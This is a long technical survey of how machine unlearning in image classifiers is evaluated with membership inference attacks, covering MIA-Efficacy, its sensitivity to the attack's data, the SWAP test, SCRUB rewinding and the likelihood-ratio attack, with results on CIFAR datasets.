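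The white-box attack of Golbari and colleagues uses a weighted sum of gradients that comes from a different theory, which applies to certain networks trained in very small steps until they classify all their training examples correctly. In theory, only the examples nearest the boundary between classes have non-zero weights, so the parameters would contain a direct trace of those examples and little of the others.

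An evaluator of unlearning, unlike most outsiders, usually has the knowledge that Suri and colleagues' attack requires. But both their theory and the 2019 theory describe models produced by ordinary training. An approximate unlearning method adjusts such a model only briefly, and the resulting parameters need not follow the distribution that either theory assumes. A cut-off that is optimal for separating members from non-members may therefore not be optimal for detecting what remains of a forgotten example.

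## Counting forgotten examples that look unseen: MIA-Efficacy

MIA-Efficacy is the share of the forget set that a membership attack labels as non-members after unlearning. It is one of five measures that Jia and colleagues use, along with the error rate on the forget set, accuracy on the retained set, accuracy on the test set, and running time. The attack is a confidence threshold or something close to one, and the evaluator fits its cut-off to the unlearned model.

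### The procedure

An evaluator already knows which examples are in each set, so the method needs no shadow models. It has three steps.

1. The evaluator draws equal numbers of examples from the retained set and the test set, and records the unlearned model's confidence on each.
2. The evaluator fits an attack that separates the two groups, with retained examples as members and test examples as non-members.
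3. The evaluator applies this attack to the forget set and counts the true negatives, which are the forgotten examples that the attack labels as non-members.

The score is then

MIA-Efficacy = true negatives / size of the forget set.

If the forget set contains 5,000 photographs and the attack labels 656 of them as non-members, the score is 13.12 percent.

The evaluator fits the attack without the forget set, unlike in tests that train an attack on the forgotten examples. The evaluator also refits the attack for every unlearned model, so two models with identical confidences on the forget set can get different scores if their confidences on the retained or test set differ.

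Jia and colleagues describe the attack as confidence-based but don't name the type of classifier. Shi and Wang (2026), in *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, follow the same steps with a support vector classifier, which looks for the boundary that separates two groups by the widest margin and penalises examples on the wrong side. If each example is a single confidence value, a straight boundary is one point on the scale from 0 to 1, so the classifier is a threshold attack with a learned τ. Support vector classifiers can also use curved boundaries, which can divide the scale into several intervals. Different papers may therefore compute MIA-Efficacy with slightly different rules.

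### Results on CIFAR-10

Jia and colleagues ran the test on ResNet-18, a standard image network, in two tasks. One removed a random 10 percent of the CIFAR-10 training set, and the other removed a whole class. They compared retraining with four approximate methods: fine-tuning, gradient ascent, influence unlearning and Fisher forgetting. Influence unlearning estimates how the parameters would have differed without the forget set and shifts them accordingly. Fisher forgetting adds random noise to the parameters, scaled by how much each one matters for the retained set.

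| Method | MIA-Efficacy, random 10% | Error on forget set, random 10% | MIA-Efficacy, whole class | Error on forget set, whole class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 13.12% | 5.41% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 14.97% | 6.83% | 75.00% | 22.53% |
| Gradient ascent | 10.04% | 7.54% | 94.03% | 93.08% |
| Fisher forgetting | 9.52% | 7.84% | 100% | 79.93% |
| Influence unlearning | 5.07% | 2.03% | 95.96% | 87.82% |

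The retrained model was not trained on the forget set in either task, yet its two scores are 87 points apart. When a whole class is removed, the retrained model gives that label almost no probability, so every removed photograph falls below any sensible cut-off. After random removal, the retrained model classified 94.6 percent of the forgotten photographs correctly, close to its 94.4 percent on the test set, and the attack classified most of them as members. If the attack rejected all of the 5.4 percent that the model misclassified, the other 7.7 points of the score came from photographs that the model classified correctly but with less confidence than it usually has on its training data.

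The ideal score in random forgetting therefore depends on how hard unseen examples are for the model. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, the retrained ResNet-18 scored 15.38 percent on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and 49.80 percent on CIFAR-100, where it misclassified about a quarter of the test images. Shi and Wang's retrained models scored 18.41 percent on CIFAR-10 with a different network and 55.79 percent on Tiny-ImageNet, a cut-down ImageNet with 200 classes. A score of 45 percent would be close to ideal on CIFAR-100 but far from it on CIFAR-10, so interpreting a score requires the retrained model's score for the same data and network.

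A high class-wise score can also suggest that a model has forgotten most of a class it still recognises. The fine-tuned model still recognised 77 percent of the photographs in the class it was supposed to forget, but the attack labelled 75 percent of the class as non-members. The mismatch was larger on SVHN, where the model still classified 89 percent of the removed class correctly but had an MIA-Efficacy of 86 percent. Fine-tuning probably lowered the model's confidence on these images without changing its answers. Confidence on retained examples is usually very close to 1, so a cut-off fitted to them can reject an image that the model still labels correctly with fairly high confidence.

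### What 13 percent implies about the attack

The forgotten examples are genuine non-members for the retrained model, so its score is also the attack's success rate on non-members. An attack that rejects 13.12 percent of unseen photographs calls the other 86.88 percent members. Suppose it also recognised every single retained photograph. Its balanced accuracy would be

½ × (100 + 13.12) = 56.56 percent.

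The attack's accuracy is at most about 56.6 percent, because any retained photograph it missed would lower the figure. This is roughly what one would expect, given that Song and colleagues' best global threshold was 57.4 percent accurate on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and the correctness rule would score 52.8 percent on Jia and colleagues' retrained model.

A weak attack leaves only a narrow range of scores for telling good unlearning from bad. In Shi and Wang's CIFAR-10 experiments, the model still classified 99.94 percent of the forget set correctly after gradient ascent and had an MIA-Efficacy of 0.98 percent. The retrained model scored 18.41 percent, so scores for partial forgetting have to fit within the roughly 17 percentage points between them.

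The attack can separate seen from unseen examples much better on CIFAR-100, where the ceiling on its balanced accuracy is 74.9 percent. MIA-Efficacy there was 49.80 percent for the retrained model, but only 11.13 percent for fine-tuning, 6.58 percent for influence unlearning and 3.80 percent for gradient ascent. Error rates on the forget set show the same gap, at under 2 percent for each approximate method and 24.76 percent for retraining. The test can therefore expose a failure clearly when the model is much less confident on unseen examples than on its training data, but CIFAR-10 is a poor dataset for it.

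### Whether a higher score is better

Jia and colleagues state that an approximate method should score close to the retrained model on each measure, and that a higher value is not necessarily better. They also write that a higher MIA-Efficacy implies the model contains less information about the forget set. The two statements are consistent in class-wise forgetting, where the retrained model scores 100 percent, the maximum. In random forgetting, they conflict whenever a method scores above the retrained model.

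Shi and Wang's paper contains the same tension. They define the score so that a higher value reflects stronger privacy protection and more complete removal, but when they discuss their results, they say that the goal is to match retraining and that a large deviation in either direction may bring unintended privacy risks. Their figures for removing a random 10 percent of CIFAR-10 show how much the choice between these two standards matters.

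| Method | MIA-Efficacy | Distance from retraining | Error on forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 18.41% | 0 | 10.54% |
| SalUn | 35.45% | 17.04 points | 6.67% |
| Random labels | 21.93% | 3.52 points | 4.14% |
| Shi and Wang's method | 16.45% | 1.96 points | 10.29% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.98% | 17.43 points | 0.06% |

The random-label method trains the model on the forget set with randomly assigned labels. SalUn does the same but changes only the parameters that matter most for the forget set. Shi and Wang's method searches along a curved path between the original model and a model already produced by another unlearning method.

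For data deletion, a method's MIA-Efficacy should be close to that of retraining, not as high as possible. By that standard SalUn and gradient ascent are almost equally bad, although SalUn has the highest score in the table and gradient ascent the lowest. The SalUn model still did better on the forgotten photographs than on ones it had never seen, classifying 93.3 percent of them correctly compared with 90.5 percent of the test set. Yet the attack classified the forgotten photographs as unseen almost twice as often as it did with the retrained model. Training on random labels had apparently left the model with the right answer but unusually low confidence on many of them. An attacker who knew to look for that combination might well pick them out, yet MIA-Efficacy would count them as successfully forgotten. On Tiny-ImageNet the random-label method scored even higher, at 86.53 percent compared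 with 55.79 percent for retraining.

A higher score can be a reasonable aim when unlearning has a different purpose. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* aims to minimize a model's performance on the forget set, a goal it describes as more relevant for content such as social biases or offensive material. One experiment removed aquarium fish from a model that sorts CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad categories, one of which is "fish". Accuracy on the aquarium fish in the training data fell from 99.99 percent to zero, while accuracy on the other four kinds of fish stayed at 98.17 percent. A retrained model would still have learned the category from those four kinds, and would probably classify many aquarium fish as "fish". Zero accuracy therefore suggests suppression, and a high MIA-Efficacy would be little evidence of whether the model resembles one that never had the data.

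Closeness to retraining is the better rule, but it isn't sufficient. On the random CIFAR-10 task, Jia and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored 14.97 percent, slightly above the retrained model. But it still classified the forgotten photographs more accurately than the test set, at 93.2 percent against 90.1 percent. That gap of 3.1 points compares with 0.2 points for the retrained model. The fine-tuned model reached the target score partly because it had become less accurate overall, with 96.6 percent accuracy on the retained set compared with 100 percent after retraining.

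Their proposed method, which fine-tunes the model while a penalty pushes its weights towards zero, came closer still. It scored 12.71 percent on MIA-Efficacy and had a 5.35 percent error rate on the forget set, both within half a point of retraining. But its accuracy was 94.7 percent on the forgotten photographs, 3.4 points higher than its 91.3 percent on the test set. Jia and colleagues report the lower test accuracy and include it when they average the distances from retraining over several measures. Averaging hides the gap between forget-set and test accuracy, which shows that forgetting was incomplete.

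### Small changes in the attack's training data

The score also depends on how many retained and test examples the evaluator uses to fit the attack. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning*, studied pruned networks, in which many weights have been set to zero to save memory and computation. They compared models trained on all the data with models retrained without 20 percent of it. For each, they varied the ratio of retained to test examples in the attack's training data by about 5 percent around one to one. With attacks based on confidence, entropy or modified entropy, they could get almost any score between 0 and 1. With an attack based only on whether the model's answer was correct, the score stayed constant over a range of ratios and then jumped to 0 or 1.

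The retrained models were affected too, which undermines MIA-Efficacy because an unlearned model is judged by how close its score is to a retrained model's. If that reference score can be anything, a close match isn't evidence that unlearning worked.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's confidences fall into three bands:

| Confidence | Share of retained examples | Share of test examples |
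|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or above | 50% | 48% |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 40% | 39% |
| Below 0.90 | 10% | 13% |

Suppose the evaluator takes 100 test examples and a similar number of retained examples, and chooses whichever cut-off makes the fewest mistakes out of 0.90, 0.99 and the two ends of the scale. Suppose also that unlearning was perfect, so the forget set has the same confidences as the test set.

| Retained examples per 100 test examples | Best cut-off | Attack's balanced accuracy | MIA-Efficacy |
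|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 51.5% | 13% |
| 97 | 0.99 | 51% | 52% |
| 95 | Above every value | 50% | 100% |

With 100 retained examples, a cut-off of 0.90 gives 97 mistakes and one of 0.99 gives 98. Removing just three retained examples makes 0.99 the better choice, and removing two more makes it best to call everything a non-member. The attack is nearly useless in all three cases, so its balanced accuracy hardly changes, but MIA-Efficacy rises from 13 to 100 percent. A support vector classifier does not count mistakes in exactly this way, but the same near-tie arises when the two groups overlap this much.

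The sudden jumps in the correctness version's score have the same cause. Retained examples outnumber test examples among the correctly classified ones only if the ratio of retained to test examples is higher than the model's test accuracy divided by its accuracy on the retained set. Below that threshold, the attack makes fewer mistakes by labeling correctly classified examples as non-members. It already labels misclassified examples that way, so the score jumps to 100 percent. The score drops to zero when retained examples outnumber test examples even among the misclassified ones.

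### How general the problem is

Xiao and colleagues' evidence is narrow. They tested small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, chose the removed data with a single random seed, and limit their conclusion to pruned models. They left out some heavily pruned networks whose accuracy had fallen to around 10 percent. Their abstract attributes the swings to changes in the amount of deleted data, but in these tests they varied the attack's training data.

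But the explanation above does not depend on pruning. The calculation for the correctness version also applies to Jia and colleagues' unpruned CIFAR-10 models. Their gradient ascent model was 93.3 percent accurate on the retained set and 89.3 percent accurate on the test set, so its score would jump to 100 percent once there were fewer than about 96 retained examples for every 100 test examples. That ratio is within the range Xiao and colleagues tried. The retrained model's score would jump at about 94, just outside that range.

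In other cases, the score should depend less on the exact cut-off. If a model retrained without cats gives every cat a confidence near zero, moving the cut-off from 0.90 to 0.99 doesn't change the score, though an attack that called everything a member or everything a non-member would still fail. Scores for the CIFAR-100 models with random forgetting should also vary less than those for the CIFAR-10 models, because the retained and test confidences differ more and the best cut-off outperforms the others by a wider margin. None of these papers tested that comparison.

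Jia and colleagues' scores on the random CIFAR-10 task varied little between trials, with standard deviations from 0.14 to 0.74 points. Every trial used equal numbers of retained and test examples, so these results can't show how much the scores depend on that ratio, and they don't contradict Xiao and colleagues. The low variation does suggest that comparisons within one paper, with one fixed procedure, are more trustworthy than comparisons between papers.

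### Safeguards

The easiest precaution is to repeat the test with slightly different ratios and fresh samples, and report the range of scores. If adding or removing five percent of the retained examples changes which method scores best, the ranking has no value. Evaluators can also give the two groups equal total weight when fitting the attack. This removes the effect of unequal numbers, but when two cut-offs nearly tie, a different sample could still change which one is chosen.

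Evaluators should report the attack's accuracy alongside MIA-Efficacy. Jia and colleagues measure the attack's success rate on the retained set, which they call MIA-Privacy, but they treat it as a separate measure of how much the model reveals about the retained data. Averaging it with the success rate on test examples would give the attack's balanced accuracy. Evaluators should calculate both rates on examples not used to fit the attack. If the balanced accuracy is close to 50 percent, as in all three rows of the invented example, MIA-Efficacy isn't evidence of anything, whether it is high or low.

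Holding back half of the test set would also provide a reference score without retraining. The evaluator fits the attack with one half and records how often it classifies examples in the other half as unseen. After successful random forgetting, this rate should be about the same for forgotten and held-back examples, whether it is 13 percent or 52. In class-wise forgetting, the held-back examples would have to come from the removed class. This check would detect a model that matches the retrained model's score only by becoming less confident about everything. It still relies on a single cut-off, so it can miss differences in confidence above or below that point. The AUC between forgotten and held-back examples avoids this problem because it uses the full ranking of confidences. It also does not depend on the proportions of the two groups.

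Xiao and colleagues replaced the attack with a comparison of which weights are zero in the unlearned network and in a network they retrained and pruned again without the removed data. This measure applies only to pruned networks and needs a retrained one for every test. It also has the usual weakness of comparing parameters, since two networks can behave alike with different weights set to zero.

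## Telling forgotten examples from unseen ones: when 50 percent means success

A more direct test measures how well an attack separates forgotten examples from examples the model was never trained on, without using the retained set. The evaluator records the unlearned model's loss on the forget set and on an equal number of test examples, fits a rule to part of this data, and measures the rule's accuracy on the rest. The ideal accuracy is usually 50 percent, the same as random guessing, whereas the ideal MIA-Efficacy score varies with the data and the network.

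### The 2023 challenge's starter notebook

The starter notebook for the NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning Challenge includes a small version of this test. It uses a ResNet-18 with 99.5 percent accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set and 88.3 percent on test images. The forget set is 5,000 training images, a tenth of the training set, and the comparison group is 5,000 test images.

The attack is a logistic regression whose only input is the loss. For an example with loss ℓ, it estimates the probability of being in the forget set as

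1 / (1 + e^−(a + bℓ)),

and labels the example as forgotten if this is at least one half. When b is negative, that means any loss up to −a/b, so the attack is a loss threshold. Fitting also determines the sign of b. If forgotten examples have higher losses than unseen ones, b comes out positive and the attack labels the examples above the cut-off as forgotten. The notebook fits the regression on 90 percent of the examples, tests it on the other 10 percent, and averages the accuracy over ten random splits.

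The attack was 57.9 percent accurate on the original model, 51.2 percent after five passes of fine-tuning on the retained set, and 50.2 percent on a model retrained without the forget set. No unlearning and perfect unlearning therefore differed by less than eight points. With 10,000 examples, chance alone can move a score by about one point in either direction, so the test hardly separates the fine-tuned model from the retrained one. Yet according to the notebook, its authors did not expect fine-tuning to do well on most measures, and fine-tuning lowered test accuracy from 88.3 to 84.0 percent. The organisers told contestants that they would score entries with a different method.

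### When a retrained model scores 50 percent

A retrained model's training data includes neither the forget set nor the test set. If the forget set is a random sample from the same source as the test set, the model's confidence has the same distribution on both. The same share of each set then falls above any cut-off, so the attack's true-positive and false-positive rates are equal and its expected accuracy is 50 percent.

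The 50 percent target changes if the forget set and test set contain different kinds of examples. Suppose the forget set contains every cat in the training data, while the test set has equal numbers of all ten classes. A model retrained without cats would have near-zero confidence in the correct label for any cat. An attack that treats very low confidence as a sign of forgetting would be right about every removed cat and wrong only about the test cats, which make up a tenth of the test set. Its accuracy would be about 95 percent, even though retraining is the ideal result. Comparing the removed cats only with test cats brings the target back to 50 percent.

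Less obvious differences, such as a shift in the data or an imbalance between classes, can also change the target, according to the notebook. People who ask for deletion may not be a random sample of users. If older people ask more often, and an age-prediction model is less accurate for them, then even a retrained model will have higher losses on the forget set than on the test set. An evaluator can match the two groups by age or use the retrained model's score as the target, which takes more computation.

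### Forgetting too much

Scores below 50 percent can also reveal which examples a model has forgotten. Suppose half of the unseen examples have a confidence at or above the cut-off, and the attack labels everything at or above it as forgotten. The attack is then right about half of the unseen examples, and its overall accuracy depends on the forget set:

| Forgotten examples at or above the cut-off | Attack accuracy | Accuracy with the rule reversed |
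|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 30% | 70% |

In the top row, the model is still unusually confident about the examples it should have forgotten. In the bottom row, unlearning has pushed its confidence on those examples below its confidence on examples it never trained on. An attacker who guesses that low-confidence examples were forgotten is right 70 percent of the time, so the removed data is as easy to identify as in the top row. To find out whether high or low confidence indicates a forgotten example, the attacker could apply the same unlearning method to their own models.

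Evaluators should therefore measure the distance from 50 percent in either direction. *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (2026), for example, reports |AUC − 0.5|. A fitted logistic regression instead learns the direction from the data, so it usually scores above 50 percent in both cases.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. If 90 percent of the examples in one half of the forget set are above the cut-off, but only 10 percent in the other half are, the overall share is 50 percent and so is the attack's accuracy. An attacker who could tell the halves apart, perhaps because one contains harder photographs, could use a different rule for each and be right 70 percent of the time.

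### How SCRUB rewinds

In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) designed SCRUB, an unlearning method that pushes the error on the forget set as high as it can. This suits the removal of biased or outdated data, but the error can end up too high for privacy, so they added a way to bring it back down.

SCRUB keeps the original model as a fixed "teacher" and trains a copy of it, the "student". Let d(x) be the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their class probabilities on example x, which is zero when the two agree exactly. The student minimises

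α × (average d on the retained set) + γ × (average loss on the retained set) − (average d on the forget set),

where α and γ set the weight of the first two terms. The student thus learns to agree with the teacher on the retained set and to disagree with it on the forget set. Pursuing both aims at once made training oscillate. SCRUB therefore alternates passes over the forget set, which increase the disagreement, with passes over the retained set, which repair the damage.

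For privacy, the error on the forget set should be only as high as a retrained model's. Rewinding estimates that level without retraining:

1. The developer sets aside validation examples with the same mix of classes as the forget set.
2. During unlearning, the developer saves a copy of the model after every pass.
3. At the end, the developer measures the final model's error on the validation examples.
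4. The developer goes back to the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure.

The reasoning is that the final model has forgotten as much as SCRUB can make it forget, so any accuracy it still has on unseen examples of those classes should come from training on the retained set, as it would in a retrained model.

Kurmanji and colleagues tested this with a classifier fitted to the losses on forgotten and test examples. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, its accuracy on held-out losses was:

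| Model | 100 photographs of one class removed | Whole class removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.3% | 71.1% |
| SCRUB | 78.0% | 52.2% |
| SCRUB with rewinding | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| Retrained | 54.0% | 49.3% |

Without rewinding, SCRUB made the 100 photographs easier to identify than if the developer had done nothing. Rewinding removed most of that excess. The remaining gap is weak evidence that SCRUB with rewinding differs from retraining, because a single test on 100 forgotten and 100 unseen photographs has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The retrained model's score of 49.3 percent after a whole class was removed implies that the unseen examples came from that class too.

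Rewinding changed the result in only one of four experiments, which covered two networks and both kinds of removal. When a whole class is removed, even a retrained model would misclassify nearly all of it, so SCRUB's error on that class can't rise much above the retrained model's. It can rise further above it when most of the class stays in the retained set. In further tests with forget sets of 100 to 200 photographs, rewinding helped most with the smaller sets.

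Rewinding can't help if SCRUB stops before the error on the forget set is high enough, which Kurmanji and colleagues acknowledge can happen. It also matches only the error rate, so a rewound model could still have unusually low confidence on photographs it classifies correctly, as SalUn's apparently did. And if SCRUB has damaged the model's recognition of the whole class, the validation error will be too high a target.

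### A score on which retraining is ideal

Even with well-matched groups, an attack seldom scores exactly 50 percent on a retrained model, because one group may happen to contain more of the examples that the attack gets wrong. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, propose a score that removes this bias. They describe evaluation as a game, as cryptographers do when they define the security of a protocol:

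1. The game randomly splits a dataset into a retained set, a forget set and a test set, with the last two equal in size.
2. The developer trains a model on the retained and forget sets, then applies the unlearning method.
3. The attacker gets access to the unlearned model and receives examples that come either all from the forget set or all from the test set. Without knowing the split, the attacker guesses which.

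The attacker's advantage is again the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, with "forgotten" as the positive answer. Tu and colleagues average this difference over all possible splits and ignore its sign. Their score, Unlearning Quality, is 1 minus the best attacker's advantage.

Retraining always has a quality of 1. Each split is paired with one that swaps the forget and test sets, and retraining produces the same model for both because it uses only the retained set. If an attack tends to label a certain photograph as forgotten, that helps it in one split and hurts it in the other, so the bias cancels.

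Since nobody can run every split, Tu and colleagues use a "SWAP test" with just one pair of twins:

advantage = ½ × |advantage in the first split + advantage in the swapped split|.

They illustrate it with six examples, A to F. On a retrained model, an attack estimates their probabilities of being forgotten as 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, and labels those at 0.5 or above as forgotten. Two imperfect unlearning methods leave traces that raise the estimates for forgotten examples by 0.1 and 0.2. The results are:

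| Model | Attack accuracy, A, B and C forgotten | Attack accuracy, D, E and F forgotten | Advantage in SWAP test | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 33% | 67% | 0 | 1 |
| Smaller trace | 50% | 67% | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Larger trace | 67% | 67% | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In the first split, an evaluator aiming for 50 percent would rank the method with the smaller trace above retraining itself. In the second, all three models have the same score, so subtracting the retrained model's accuracy would not separate them either. The SWAP test ranks the models correctly in both splits.

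Two unrelated random splits would not work, because some examples would be in the forget set both times and others in the test set both times. An attacker with a list of those examples could classify them perfectly without using the model. The cancellation also depends on the attacker not knowing the split. A logistic regression refitted to the true labels after each swap, as in the challenge notebook, could reverse its direction and keep the bias.

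The SWAP test requires training a second original model, with the test set in place of the forget set. It therefore evaluates an unlearning method in a trial run, and an organisation could not use it to check a single model already in service. Tu and colleagues also restrict their analysis to random splits, so it does not cover removing a whole class.

### What the SWAP test found

Tu and colleagues ran the test on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the training data as the forget set. They used four black-box attacks: a classifier trained on shadow models, and three rules based on correctness, confidence and modified entropy. Each attack classifies one example at a time, so a quality of Q corresponds to an attack accuracy of 1 − Q/2.

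| Method | Quality | Equivalent attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.587 | 70.7% |
| Retraining the last layer only | 0.576 | 71.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.628 | 68.6% |
| SalUn | 0.689 | 65.6% |
| Fisher forgetting | 0.709 | 64.6% |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 0.888 | 55.6% |
| Full retraining | 0.993 | 50.4% |

Selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the parameters that are unusually important for the forget set, came closest to retraining. Retraining only the last layer had no measurable effect. The experiment left about 30 percent of the data for training, so the original models were only 66 percent accurate on test data. This gave the attacks a stronger signal than they would have on a good CIFAR-10 model.

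The ranking was mostly stable across dataset sizes, networks and forget-set sizes, but the scores varied. Fisher forgetting scored 0.79 in one experiment and 0.90 in another with the same dataset, network and share of data to forget. When the forget set was 40 percent of the training data, both Fisher forgetting and SalUn overtook selective synaptic dampening. Small differences in quality are therefore a poor reason to choose one method over another.

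Tu and colleagues also proved that an unlearning method with an (ε, δ) guarantee limits any attacker's advantage to

2 × (1 − (2 − 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)).

With δ at zero, the limit is about 0.10 when ε is 0.1, but it reaches 1 when ε is about 1.1 and then rules nothing out. One experiment tested the connection on models trained with differential privacy and no unlearning. Quality rose from 0.587 without differential privacy to 0.932 with ε at 600 and 0.972 with ε at 50. This agrees with the expected trend, but these values of ε are too large to test the limit. In a separate experiment with a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 8s, the advantage fell from 0.010 to 0.003 as ε fell from 0.8 to 0.3, far below the limits of about 0.76 and 0.30.

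Quality is defined by the best possible attacker, but the experiments use the best of a few known attacks, so the measured quality can be too high. One comparison in the experiments suggests that it was. On the models without differential privacy, the ordinary AUC between forgotten and test examples was 62 percent with no unlearning and 75.6 percent after selective synaptic dampening. By that measure, the method made the forgotten examples easier to find, even though it had the best approximate result in the table. An AUC of 75.6 percent means that some cut-off on the attack's score has an advantage of at least 30 points, but the method's quality of 0.888 implies an advantage of 11. The attacks used to measure quality probably had cut-offs that did not suit the models this method produces.

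*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) also finds that results depend on the attack. It compares SalUn with another unlearning method by how close the attack's accuracy on each is to its accuracy on a retrained model, and which method ranks higher can change with the attack.

### Following the attack during unlearning

Most evaluations test the model once before unlearning and once after. In *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks*, Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack after each of 30 passes of unlearning. Instead of a threshold, their attack used a random forest of 100 decision trees, trained on the outputs of five shadow models. They measured how well it separated unseen examples from the forget set, where the target was 50 percent, and from the retained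 set.

They deliberately overfitted the original models until training accuracy was about 30 points above test accuracy, which gave unlearning a strong signal to remove. The forget set was a fifth of the training data. These are approximate attack accuracies at the start and end of five runs:

| Data and network | Unlearning method | Forgotten against unseen | Retained against unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
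| CIFAR-10, fully connected | Gradient ascent | 83% to 77% | 82% to 82% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | SCRUB | 83% to 55% | 83% to 75% |
| Faces, fully connected | Gradient ascent | 90% to 48% | 90% to 65% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | SFTC | 55% to 42% | 57% to 80% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | SFTC | 50% to 40% | 42% to 90% |

SFTC fine-tunes the model on the retained set while training it to be confused about the forget set. In the last two runs, the attack became much better at recognising the retained examples. Tsiolakis and colleagues attribute this to the intensive fine-tuning, which raises the model's confidence on the retained data. Unlearning some people's data can therefore make everyone else in the training set easier to identify, and a test limited to the forget set would not detect this.

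They treat the fall to 42 and 40 percent as a success, but if the groups were equal in size, reversing the rule would give 58 and 60 percent. On the ResNet, the attack was no better than guessing at first, but by the end it could identify the forgotten images by their unusually low membership scores. Their formula pools the correct guesses on both groups, and the retained set is four times as large as the forget set. Both columns can have a 50 percent baseline only if the evaluator draws equal samples. Otherwise, part of the divergence could come from the sizes of the groups.

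A score near 50 percent can also come from a damaged model. In the run on faces, gradient ascent brought the attack score close to the target, but Tsiolakis and colleagues judged that it had gone too far and partly ruined the model's predictions. Stopping after 22 passes would have kept the score for retained data at 90 percent, with the forget score at 75 percent. They recommend tracking the attack score throughout the run to choose when to stop. Tracking helps to spot damage, but the score at the chosen point is no longer independent evidence. A run that starts at 83 percent and would end at 42 has to pass close to 50, whether or not the model at that moment resembles a retrained one. A fair check would use different forgotten and unseen examples, and preferably a different attack.

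### Reporting the area under the curve

Many evaluators now report an attack's AUC for telling forgotten examples from unseen ones, which doesn't require choosing a cut-off. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues, 2026) uses it alongside direct comparisons with a retrained model and gives 0.50 as the ideal.

An AUC target of 0.50 suits the random forget sets in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*. Other experiments in the paper use the tenth of the training data with the highest losses, or the tenth on which the model's two highest class probabilities are closest together. Those examples would probably be harder for a retrained model than ordinary test examples, which would put its AUC below 0.50. A method that reached exactly 0.50 on them would then have left the model too confident. The paper allows for this by also measuring how far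 the AUC is from the retrained model's.

Forgotten and unseen photographs can have different confidence distributions even when the AUC is 50 percent. Suppose half of the unseen photographs have a confidence of 0.40 and half have 0.99, while unlearning has left every forgotten photograph at 0.80. A forgotten photograph has the higher confidence in exactly half of all pairs, so the AUC is 50 percent. But a rule that labels everything above 0.60 as forgotten is 75 percent accurate, and one that labels everything between 0.70 and 0.90 as forgotten classifies every photograph correctly.

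An average can also hide a few exposed examples, so *Learning with Unlearning* (Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang, 2026) compares the model's confidence on each forgotten example with other models' confidence on the same example.

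## Attacks tailored to each example and what they reveal about unlearning

Since the best cut-off differs between examples, an attacker can do better by comparing the target model's confidence on an example with that of other models, some trained on the example and some not. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced an attack based on this comparison, called the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA. According to Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, LiRA is widely regarded as the best black-box attack when false positives have to be extremely rare. Researchers have since adapted it to unlearning, where it has detected supposedly forgotten examples that simpler tests missed.

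### How the likelihood-ratio attack works

To test one photograph, the attacker takes four steps.

1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random samples of data, half of them with the photograph and half without it.
2. The attacker records each shadow model's confidence p in the correct label and converts it to φ(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).
3. The attacker fits one normal curve to the values from the models that trained on the photograph, and another to the values from the models that did not. This takes only two averages and two standard deviations.
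4. The attacker queries the target model, converts its confidence in the same way, and divides the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second. A ratio above a chosen threshold counts as membership.

The second step converts confidences because they pile up near 0 and 1, where a normal curve fits them badly. A normal curve also fits the cross-entropy loss badly. The conversion spreads out values at the ends of the scale, so confidences of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999 become about 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9.

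Suppose two photographs have these averages, with a standard deviation of 1 throughout:

| | Hard photograph | Easy photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Average φ, models that did not train on it | −1 | 5 |
| Average φ, models that trained on it | 2 | 6 |
| Target model's confidence | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Target model's φ | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Likelihood ratio | about 160 | about 0.4 |

The target's output on the hard photograph is about 160 times as likely if that photograph was a member as if it was not. The target is more confident on the easy photograph, but that output is slightly more likely if the photograph was not a member. A global confidence threshold would instead rank the easy photograph as the more likely member.

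LiRA is based on a 1933 result by Neyman and Pearson. At any given false-positive rate, no test finds more members than one that compares how probable the evidence is if the example was in the training data and if it was not. In principle the evidence is the entire trained model, but nobody can calculate that probability. LiRA instead uses a single confidence value and assumes normal distributions, so it only approximates the best test.

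Testing a new photograph this way requires new shadow models whose training data includes it. Carlini and colleagues therefore also describe an offline version, which uses only models trained in advance without the photograph. It estimates how often the photograph would get a confidence as high as the target's if it were a non-member. Researchers who attack a whole dataset can use the same shadow models for every example. If each of 256 shadow models trains on a random half of the data, every example has about 128 models that trained on it and 128 that did not.

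### Finding members when false positives must be rare

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting an attack's true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate instead of its accuracy, because accuracy can hide the fact that a few people are badly exposed. They trained each target model on 25,000 of 50,000 images and used the rest as non-members.

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members found, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Members found, CIFAR-100 |
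|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Modified entropy, threshold per class | 59.5% | 0.1% | 77.3% | 1.4% |
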